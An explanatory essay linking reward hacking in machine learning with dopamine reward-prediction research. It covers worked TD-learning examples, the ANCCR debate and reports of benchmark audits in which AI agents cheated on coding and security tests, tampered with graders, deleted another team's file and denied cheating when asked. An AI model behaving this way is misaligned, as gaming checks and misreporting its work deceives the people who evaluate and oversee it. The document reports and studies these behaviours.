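# Reward hacking and the brain: shared research questions for machine learning, neurology and psychology

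## Reward and reward hacking: the basic ideas

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers train programs by scoring their behaviour, and the programs often find ways to score well without doing the intended task. Brains learn from reward signals too. Some neurological patients and many drug users behave in ways that look a lot like reward hacking, and healthy people do something similar when an employer or an exam rewards the wrong thing. These may not all be the same phenomenon, and finding out takes evidence from machine learning, neurology and psychology. Researchers in these fields often use the same words in different senses, so the terms need defining first.

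### A robot and its cleaning fluid

Suppose a company builds a robot to clean floors. Cleanliness is hard to measure automatically, so the engineers measure something easier. They put a meter on the fluid tank and give the robot one point for every 10 millilitres of cleaning fluid it uses. This ordinarily works, because a robot that mops more floor uses more fluid.

The points are the reward, the signal that training pushes a learner to get more of. The rule "one point per 10 millilitres" is the reward function. Fluid use is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can reward directly. The grader is the automated process that does the scoring, in this case the meter and the software that turns its reading into points. The grader can go wrong even when the rule stays the same. A robot that makes the meter spin freely is changing the process that produces its reward, a kind of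 reward hacking that researchers call reward tampering.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation: mop when the floor is dirty, refill when the tank is empty. Its value for a situation, or state, is the total future reward it expects from there. Engineers usually let later rewards count for a little less, which gives

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ for the one after, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Say γ is 0.9. Mopping the kitchen uses 200 millilitres and earns 20 points at once. Two moves away there is an open drain, and the robot has a full two-litre tank. Going to the drain earns nothing for two moves and then 200 points on the third, so the plan is worth 0.81 × 200 = 162 points now, leaving aside whatever comes afterwards. The drain wins easily.

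The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. Nobody has to tell the robot about drains, because one accidental spill over the drain may be enough to start this process. The engineers then see record scores, even though the kitchen is dirty.

### Training a language model by reward

A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Its developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it useful. The model is the policy, the text so far is the situation, and the next fragment is the action. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which fragment it produces.

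In training from human ratings, a language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. People are too slow to judge millions of answers, so engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

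The reward model's score is a proxy for the raters' preference, which is itself a proxy for a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes how models learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, sometimes to the point of writing incoherent text that scores well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a milder case. OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The language models started mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train newer models, which picked up the habit as well.

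Training from automatic checks uses a program instead of raters. It suits tasks where a program can test the result, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or fixing a software bug. To fix a bug, the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code. When it stops, the grader runs a set of tests. In the simplest version, it returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in attempts with above-average scores more likely.

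The weakness is that one number covers the whole attempt. A model gets 1 whether it works out the repair or copies the official one from the project's history, and training strengthens the copying as much as it would have strengthened the reasoning. Such copying is not rare in testing. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which a second AI model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved rather than derived.

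### What counts as reward hacking

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Theorists have a formal version, in which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true goal. Two other kinds of failure meet only one of the two conditions in Efroni's definition, and people often confuse them with reward hacking.

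One is honest error. Çağatan and Zhao took a set of small grid puzzles that AI safety researchers designed in 2017 and rewrote them as text for language models. In one puzzle, the agent has to get past lava to a goal, and the reward matches what the designers want. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrongly reasoned that it was in line with the safe gap and moved up while it was still below a lava tile, which lowered its score.

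The other is learning the wrong goal under a correct reward, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the robot's fluid meter is replaced by an inspector who always judges the floor correctly, and the dirt in every training room happens to lie by the window. A robot that has learned "mop the dirt" and one that has learned "mop by the window" will both get perfect scores. Their scores will differ only in a new house where the dirt lies elsewhere and the inspector marks the window-mopper down. The reward function was correct throughout, but training never included a room where the two goals required different behaviour.

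Writers use the term "reward hacking" loosely here. Rogero applies it to a 2018 case in which networks learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But if the diagnoses in the training data were right, the case looks closer to the robot by the window than to the robot at the drain.

The distinction matters in practice because more training affects these cases differently. Under a correct reward, training in more varied houses should correct the robot that mops windows, and practice should reduce honest errors. Under the fluid meter, more training makes the robot better at pouring. Çağatan and Zhao saw roughly this when they trained four open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, directly on the reward in their puzzles. The reward the models received went up. A hidden score, which tracked what the designers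 wanted and which the models never received, did not improve and sometimes fell.

Individual cases can still be hard to classify. In a puzzle based on a boat race, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a circuit, and it earns points from arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, which looks like reward hacking. But it averaged only 9.43 points of visible reward, while another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and averaged 24.07. Repeating the tile earned less than completing laps, so GPT-5-mini's behavior was at least partly a failure to find the better strategy. The prompts also didn't state the aim of the race. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, less than half the Thinking model's score without that instruction.

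The opposite mistake is possible too. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets itself be switched off, the Thinking model got an excellent hidden score of 41.27. It mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have called this model safe. Outcomes are a poor guide to motives, which is one reason to bring in fields that have spent a century studying the motives of animals and people.

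### The brain's reward system

The midbrain contains a small population of neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Many of their fibres run to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. The dopamine that arrives there strengthens or weakens recently active connections, which is the nearest thing in the brain to adjusting the weights in a machine. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as energy, water and temperature. It therefore performs part of the role of a reward function, since how rewarding a slice of bread is depends on how hungry the person is. Food is a primary reward for a hungry person, which means that it is rewarding without any learning, whereas people have to learn to find a banknote rewarding. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps goals and plans in mind, compares options by their likely results,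 and can sometimes override a habit. These regions all influence one another, and none of them is "the policy" or "the reward function" in the way that a file on an engineer's computer can be. Neuroscientists also tend to use "reward" for the food or juice itself, but the proper counterpart of the robot's points is the neural activity that the juice triggers.

A bigger difference between the two cases is that the robot's engineers can say what they wanted, whereas nobody wrote down what hunger is for. We could judge the brain's rewards by evolution's standard, which is whether the behaviour helps to leave descendants, or by the person's own considered aims. These standards often conflict. Sex with contraception, for example, defeats the evolutionary "purpose" of a strong reward but suits the people involved. Anyone who claims that a brain is reward hacking therefore has to specify which purpose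 the behaviour defeats.

### What each field can contribute

Machine learning researchers can train a model, go back to the starting point, change only the reward function, train again and compare the results. No neurologist can do this with a person. Machine learning researchers can also read every weight in a model, although that alone doesn't tell them what each weight does. These advantages are smaller for the strongest systems. Çağatan and Zhao point out that most recent examples of reward hacking were found after the fact in commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, which is why they worked with small open ones.

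Neurologists study patients in whom disease has damaged particular parts of the reward system or drugs have turned its signals up or down. Many of these patients were living ordinary lives beforehand. A doctor can't rerun a patient's life but can change a dose and watch what happens, and the patient can describe what an urge feels like. However, illness, treatment and personality vary together, so causes are harder to identify than in a training run.

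Psychologists have tests that distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. In a classic one, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar. Away from the lever, the experimenter pairs sugar with illness so that the rat comes to dislike it, then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses much less, it was working for the sugar, and if it presses as before, it was acting from habit. AI researchers have begun to run comparable tests on language models by giving a model different information about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

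### How common reward hacking is now

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking test gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It also gives the rates at the high end of the ranking of 20 models, which were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

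The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Small differences near the top mean less, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. According to Faisal, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is bad conduct, but it is hard to tell whether it was reward hacking or a careless mistake.

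Other tests have found much higher rates of cheating in strong models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of hacking exercises. The audit found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Of two earlier audits of similar material, one had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. Explicit warnings cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning.

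Part of the spread comes from how studies detect hacking. Efroni notes that most rely on human inspection or on another AI model as judge, and that both are unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect their use automatically. Task difficulty probably matters at least as much. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then across the file system, and these searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. Similarly, in a benchmark that Rogero cites, models that did not cheat on standard tasks started to cheat on harder versions. Gray Swan deliberately used ordinary tasks, so 0.8% is a fair estimate for everyday work but probably too low for problems that the model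 can't solve honestly.

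## Reward prediction error in machines and in dopamine neurons

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted before. The larger this surprise, the further the learner's policy shifts. The cleaning robot's first spill over the drain, for example, earned far more points than the robot had predicted. Many machine learning algorithms compute the error explicitly. Since the late 1990s, most neuroscientists have believed that dopamine neurons signal it too, which is a large part of the reason to think that a drug user and a cheating AI agent might share a mechanism. Since 2022, however, a laboratory in San Francisco has argued that dopamine does something else, and its experiments have become hard to dismiss.

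### From conditioning to temporal-difference learning

The idea comes from animal psychology. In a conditioning experiment, an animal receives a cue, such as a tone or an odour, shortly before something important, such as food or a shock. Whether the animal learns to connect the two depends on contingency, meaning how much the cue changes the chance of the outcome. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Robert Rescorla overturned psychologists' earlier assumption that enough pairings were sufficient. Animals freeze at a cue that comes before shocks, but they don't freeze if shocks are just as frequent without the cue.

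Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a mechanism in 1972. After each trial, the prediction attached to every cue that was present changes as follows:

change in V(cue) = α × (outcome − combined prediction of all the cues present)

V(cue) is how much of the outcome the animal expects because of that cue. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a single trial gets. The model explains Rescorla's result if we treat the experimental box as a cue. When shocks come at random, the animal learns to expect them in the box, so little surprise remains to drive learning about the tone.

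The model also explains a finding called blocking. Suppose a rat already expects food after a tone, and the experimenter then starts turning on a light with the tone. The food still comes as expected, so the term in brackets is zero and the rat learns almost nothing about the light.

Rescorla and Wagner treated a trial as one indivisible event, which leaves out how long the food takes to arrive. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limitation with temporal-difference learning, which updates each prediction towards the reward received plus the next prediction. At every step the learner computes an error, δ:

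δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) is the value the learner gave to the state it has just left. During the step it received a reward r, which is often zero, and reached a new state with its own value, V(next state). The discount γ works as it did for the robot. The sum r + γV(next state) is a new estimate of the same quantity as V(state), and usually a better one, because it includes the observed result of one step. If the new estimate is higher, the learner raises V(state) by α × δ.

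A learner can correct its predictions before any reward arrives. A backgammon program that moves from a position it rates at 0.5 to one it rates at 0.7 can correct the first rating without waiting to see who wins or storing the whole game. In *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida credits this efficiency for the success of TD-Gammon, a program that reached human level on the weak computers of the 1990s.

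### A worked example

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and a reward of 1 follows one step later. Let α be 0.5, and let γ be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The state before the tone is "waiting". Most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting, so let the value of this state stay at 0. The state after the reward is also worth 0, because no further reward is due. Only V(tone) changes, and it starts at 0.

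On the first trial the tone has a value of 0, so the error when it sounds is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The reward then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the learner moves from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.5 when the tone sounds, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before any reward has come. The error at the reward falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

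| Trial | V(tone) before the trial | Error at the tone | Error at the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

After many trials, nearly all of the error has moved from the reward to the tone. If the reward then does not come, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(tone) falls.

With two cues in a row, a tone and then a light, the error moves back one cue at a time. The first trial raises only the light's value. The second trial raises the tone's value to 0.25, because the tone now leads to a light with a value of 0.5. The tone first produces an error on the third trial.

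### Recordings from dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this algorithm with recordings from the midbrains of monkeys. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how the neurons responded. At first, they kept firing at their usual rate when a light came on, and fired faster when the monkey then got juice. After training, they fired faster at the light instead of the juice. If no juice followed, their firing dipped below the usual rate. These are the three patterns in the worked example, and other teams later found them in rodents.

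Dopamine neurons also respond to the timing of a reward. According to *Timing and expectation of reward*, a modelling paper that reviews the early recordings, the neurons fired a burst when juice came sooner than expected, as if nothing had predicted it. Their firing then did not dip at the moment when the juice had originally been due. The theory accounts for the missing dip only if the monkey stops expecting juice once it has had some, a reasonable assumption that has to be added to the model.

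Later work has made the match quantitative. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes an experiment in which monkeys did a task with several steps, and the chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence. At each step, their dopamine neurons tracked the sum of discounted future rewards minus the earlier prediction. The fit is looser for individual cells, which differ in how they weigh good and bad surprises. The theory of distributional coding is an attempt to explain this variation.

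To test whether the burst causes learning, which recordings can't show, neuroscientists use optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an optical fibre makes the cells fire or silences them. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues combined this with blocking, in which rats that already expect sugar after one cue normally learn little about a second cue added to it. They made the rats' dopamine neurons fire just as the expected sugar arrived, and these rats did learn about the second cue. The sugar was no more surprising than before, so the artificial burst must have caused the learning. But it might have worked by imitating a prediction error, or by marking the sugar as an event worth learning about. Much of the later dispute is between these two explanations.

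### Learning from stimulation instead of water

Water or sugar triggers learning all over the brain, which makes it hard to find where the error is computed. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), from Uchida's laboratory, avoided this problem by replacing water with light that stimulated the ends of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. They gave mice two odours. The light followed one odour on 75% of its trials, and nothing followed the other. The experimenters adjusted the stimulation for each mouse so that it released about as much dopamine as a drop of water would.

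Over days of training, dopamine in the five stimulated mice began to rise at the first odour. It dipped when the expected stimulation did not come, and predicted stimulation released less dopamine than unpredicted stimulation. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these changes. The learned signals were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. They may have been this small because the stimulation was confined to one small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards contribute something that the stimulation lacked.

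The next question was how a burst of dopamine at one moment leads to a prediction at an earlier one. The striatum has two main types of cell, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. After training, the D1 cells responded more strongly to the odour that came before stimulation, while the D2 cells did not change. The D1 cells' extra activity lasted through the trial, and they didn't react to the dopamine itself. They therefore behaved like V in the formula, the estimate of future reward.

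The experimenters then drove the D1 cells directly in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light pulses, including steady trains and ramps, and measured the effect on dopamine. The D1 cells' activity followed each pattern, while the dopamine neurons responded to changes in it. A steady train produced a burst when it started and a dip when it stopped. D1 cells inhibit the cells they connect to, so the burst presumably occurs because some of them silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. The two cell types form a loop. Dopamine adjusts the D1 cells' response to a cue, and the dopamine neurons then receive the change in the D1 cells' activity, which is γV(next state) − V(state).

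Campbell and colleagues also estimated the discount factor, γ, from the dopamine response. If value stays constant at v, the formula gives γv − v, which is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is smaller. During long trains of pulses, dopamine settled below its usual level, and it settled lower when the pulses were faster. The best fit was a γ of 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. An earlier study of mice that waited for rewards found 0.56, though another found about 0.9. If the link is confirmed, the balance of fast excitation and slower inhibition in this loop may help determine how impatient an animal is.

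In a last experiment, thirsty mice learned that an odour predicted real water, and the experimenters then temporarily silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water grew much larger, while the response to unpredicted water stayed the same. The theory implies this result if silencing the region removes the prediction. The experiment is the best evidence that the loop matters outside an artificial set-up.

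In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Nathaniel Daw of Princeton, who models decision-making, called the work "a really beautiful study". Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted in the same article that the stimulation had changed the mice's facial movements, but that nobody had yet shown that it changed their choices. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions may have contributed. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

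### The rival theory: looking back from the reward

In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, uses an example to introduce his laboratory's model, the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"). If you feel sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, you search your memory for a likely cause, settle on the restaurant, and avoid it from then on. You can learn this without continually predicting nausea during the meal.

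In ANCCR the animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. When something meaningful happens, such as a drop of sugar, it checks what came before. It compares how often a tone preceded sugar with how often a tone would have been around anyway. This backward association then has to become a forecast, which takes Bayes' rule:

P(sugar follows tone) = P(tone preceded sugar) × P(sugar) / P(tone)

Suppose an hour contains 100 tones and 10 drops of sugar, and every drop follows a tone. The backward association, from sugar to tone, is then 1. Multiplying it by the ratio of drops to tones, 10/100, gives the forecast that a tone will bring sugar 10% of the time. The model combines the backward association with the forecast and subtracts whatever other cues already explain. If the tone turns out to cause sugar, it also becomes a meaningful event, and the animal starts looking for causes of the tone.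 Dopamine signals that the current event is meaningful in this sense and starts the search for its causes.

In most classic experiments, ANCCR and temporal-difference learning predict nearly the same dopamine responses. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, therefore devised eleven tests for which the two models' predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice and reported that the results fit ANCCR better in all eleven.

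The simplest test used mice that had never been in an experiment. They received drops of sugar solution at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew over successive drops in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The response was also larger after a long gap between drops, whereas a prediction error should be smaller when an expected reward is overdue.

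Other tests used a tone that came 3 seconds before sugar. When the experimenters lengthened the delay to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although the longer delay should have lowered the tone's discounted value. When the sugar stopped altogether, the mice stopped licking for it, yet dopamine still rose at the tone long afterwards. With two cues in a row, the responses to both grew together at first instead of moving back from the later cue to the earlier one. In the last test, the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Under temporal-difference learning, this should have prevented the mice from learning and made dopamine dip at the first cue. Every mouse learned the task, and dopamine rose at the first cue.

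### The trouble with states

Jeong and colleagues conceded an important limit to these results. V(state) depends on how a mouse divides its world into states, which nobody can observe. The same formula gives different predictions depending on whether the mouse treats the whole gap between trials as one state or as a sequence, and on whether it notices when the rules change. Namboodiri regards this freedom as a serious fault, because a theory that can adapt to any result is untestable. Joseph Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon told The Transmitter that his group had rerun the tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. In his view, the 2022 paper refuted one version of the theory but not the whole family.

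Uchida responded by looking for effects that should appear in every version. In a 2020 experiment, his group put mice in a virtual corridor and suddenly teleported them closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine jumped after a forward teleport and dropped after a backward one, as it should if it tracks changes in value. He writes in The Transmitter that ANCCR does not reproduce this, although Jeong and colleagues had claimed that it did. He adds that dopamine dips further when a missing reward had a 90% chance of arriving than when it had a 10% chance, and that ANCCR needs arbitrary extra assumptions to match this.

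Both sides have also tried to explain dopamine ramps, in which dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A prediction error should not be predictable, so the ramps seem to conflict with the standard theory. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that the brain has a quick planning system as well as slowly learned values. If V(next state) includes the planner's estimate, but only the slow value is subtracted, an error remains until the slow values catch up, and it grows as the reward gets nearer. The ramp should also fade with long training, as it did in one earlier experiment with mice on a track.

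Namboodiri's group used ANCCR to predict instead that ramps depend on the pace of events. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps when trials came about 8 seconds apart and none when they came about 55 seconds apart. They admit that the fading in the earlier experiment does not fit easily with their explanation. Each theory explains one ramp result well, so these results do not show which theory is right.

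### Free water and announced water

The most careful test supporting prediction error takes up Rescorla's question about contingency. Qian and colleagues, also in Uchida's laboratory, taught 30 mice that water followed odour A on 75% of trials. For one group, they then added water at other times without warning. For a second group, they added the same amount of water but announced it with a new odour, C. Contingency, usually measured as the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups.

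Mice given free water licked less after odour A, while mice given announced water licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the first group (eight mice) and only a little in the second (five mice), though these are small samples.

A temporal-difference model can explain this through the value of waiting, which the worked example set to zero. When free water may arrive at any moment, waiting is worth more, so odour A is less of an improvement. Suppose that odour A is worth 0.7 and waiting used to be worth 0.1, which made the error at the odour 0.6. If free water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the error falls to 0.4. Announced water always comes a few seconds after odour C, so the model discounts it more than free water, and the value of waiting rises less.

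To fit the data quantitatively, Qian and colleagues had to assume that mice divide the gap between trials into an early part and a late part and grow steadily more confident that they are in the late part. Two findings give this assumption some independent support. Odour B signalled that no water would come for a while, and mice with free water stopped licking when they smelled it, then gradually resumed. A small neural network trained only to predict reward also developed similar internal states without anyone specifying them.

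ANCCR relies on average rates of events, which were nearly the same in the two groups, so it predicted nearly the same dopamine responses in both. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none produced the observed pattern. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, took the result as reaffirming that dopamine neurons signal temporal-difference errors.

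In a January 2026 reply from Namboodiri's group, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues argue that mice generalize between cues. If odours A and C both come before the same water, a mouse may partly treat them both as "an odour that brings water". In the group with announced water, some odour still precedes every drop, which protects the link between odour A and water, whereas free water does not. With generalization added, ANCCR fits the data. As evidence that the mice did generalize, Jeong and colleagues point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast.

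This is plausible, but the assumption was added after the result was known, and Namboodiri objects when defenders of prediction error do the same. Replacing odour C with something very different, such as a flash of light, could separate the two explanations. If generalization protects odour A, the replacement should weaken that protection, while the value of waiting would stay the same. Qian and colleagues propose another test, in which shortening the interval between a reward and the next odour C should further reduce the response to odour A.

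### Forgetting a cue

The same 2026 paper includes an experiment that is harder for the other side to explain. When a tone stops bringing sugar, a mouse soon stops licking, which is called extinction. If the sugar returns, the mouse relearns the tone within a few trials, so it can't have forgotten. According to ANCCR, this is because the backward association, how often a tone preceded sugar, changes only when sugar arrives. No sugar arrives during extinction, so the memory stays intact while the forecast drops to zero. Erasing the memory would require giving the mouse sugar without the tone.

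Jeong and colleagues trained mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. They then played one group only tone A, without sugar. For another group, they also mixed in trials of tone B, still followed by sugar half the time. Both groups stopped licking at tone A. After a period in which neither tone brought sugar, the experimenters restored the original rules. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned the tone. In another group, the experimenters suppressed dopamine whenever sugar followed tone B. These mice kept the memory of tone A.

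Defenders of prediction error have an established account of extinction, in which the animal decides that it has entered a new situation and sets the old memory aside. One such model could explain the first two groups, since hearing tone B with sugar would suggest that the situation had not changed. The experimenters therefore separated the two experiences in a third group, which had five days of tone A without sugar and then several days of tone B with sugar. These mice should have set aside the old memory of tone A before tone B began, yet they also relearned tone A slowly. The neural network that had worked well for Qian and colleagues also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

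### The time between rewards

The learning rate of 0.5 in the worked example was chosen by hand. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate in mice depends on the time between rewards. They trained mice for about an hour a day to expect sugar after a brief tone. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart.

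The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. With ten times the spacing between trials, mice learned about ten times as much from each one, so the total training time was about the same. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Gaps of 30 and 300 seconds fit the same proportional relationship. It did not hold when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials but they took 3.6.

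The experimenters tested four other possible explanations for why mice learned in fewer trials when the trials were widely spaced. Mice that got only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly, so having fewer trials per day did not explain the effect. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't speed up their learning. Adding distracting tones between widely spaced trials didn't slow learning. Adding chocolate milk between them slowed it only slightly, to 12 trials, which suggests that mice track the time between rewards of the same kind.

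ANCCR implies this rule. The backward association changes only when a reward arrives, while the overall rates of tones and rewards change continuously. Applying Bayes' rule to them makes sense only if they all cover the same stretch of the past. So if rewards come a tenth as often, each one must shift the association ten times as much. Temporal-difference learning has no such requirement, because it updates at every moment. Burke and colleagues tried a version of it in which waiting has a value, but it still needed more total time when trials were further apart. Making its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards brought it close to the mice's behaviour, but nothing in the theory explains why the rate should change that way.

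They also found that the dips appeared later than expected. In the worked example, the error when a reward fails to come is as large as the error at the tone, but negative, so the dip and the response to the tone should develop together. In mice that got sugar on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107.

Most of these experiments use licking to measure what a mouse has learned, but that measure now looks less reliable. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine can also drive licking directly. If so, changing dopamine may change how much a mouse licks without changing what it expects. Other groups have different theories of what dopamine does. Joshua Dudman's group at the Janelia Research Campus holds that it sets the learning rate,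 and Erin Calipari's group at Vanderbilt University holds that it tracks novelty.

Neither main theory in its published form covers all the evidence. The circuit between the striatum and the dopamine neurons seems to compute something very close to a temporal difference over a few seconds. Namboodiri told Mesa that this does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the current state with the previous one. Over hours and days, the standard formula with a fixed learning rate describes mouse learning poorly, and the spacing rule is the strongest evidence of this. A temporal-difference circuit whose learning rate depends on something like ANCCR's backward search might reconcile the two theories. Nearly all the decisive experiments come from two laboratories, each testing its own theory on mice, so results from a third would be very useful.

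### Which conclusions about reward hacking depend on the dispute

The dispute doesn't affect machines, because engineers write the formula into the program. Training a language model on automatic checks uses a crude version of the formula, in which the prediction is the average score for a task.

The first successful hack therefore produces a large positive error, as an honest solution with the same score would. But the error disappears once the hack is routine. If every attempt at a task cheats and scores 1, the average is also 1, so every error is zero and training has nothing to correct. Engineers who watched for unusually large errors might catch a new exploit but would miss an old one.

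Campbell's mice learned to respond to an odour that was followed by a burst of dopamine but no water. Whether the burst means "better than expected" or "find out what caused this", it can teach an animal without any of the benefits that normally go with it. A brain's teaching signal can therefore be triggered directly. Neither theory explains how the brain decides that water is rewarding, which Daw listed among the open questions when Mesa interviewed him. Reward hacking depends on that decision at least as much as on the prediction error.

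The theories disagree about how to undo a bad habit. Under simple temporal-difference learning, a cue loses its value when the reward stops following it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and soon approaches zero. If ANCCR is right, the habit is only suppressed, and it returns quickly once the reward does. Erasing it would require giving the same reward without the cue. Jeong and colleagues found this pattern with alcohol in mice. They also report preliminary human data in which people who received cocaine in a treatment setting used less of it over the following year. That result needs a controlled trial, and they warn that the treatment setting could itself become a trigger. The theories also disagree about drugs that imitate the error signal, since a false prediction error and a false sign of importance should have different long-term effects.

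Machines and animals also differ in how they learn loopholes that pay off only occasionally. An AI agent with a fixed learning rate learns a loophole more slowly when it pays off less often. But when Burke and colleagues gave mice sugar after half the tones instead of all of them, the mice that learned needed about the same number of tones, 87 against 94, because each reward taught them twice as much. They did lick far less in the end, and two of the ten never learned. If people are similar, catching half of all padded expense claims may make staff pad them less often without much delaying when they learn that padding works.

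The broadest claim is that addiction and reward hacking in machines are the same failure, produced by the same mechanism. This can be true only if dopamine signals a prediction error roughly like the one machines compute. If dopamine instead marks events whose causes are worth finding, the two failures may still look alike in behavior, but we could learn much less about one from an experiment on the other.

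## Theories carried from one field to the other and tested there

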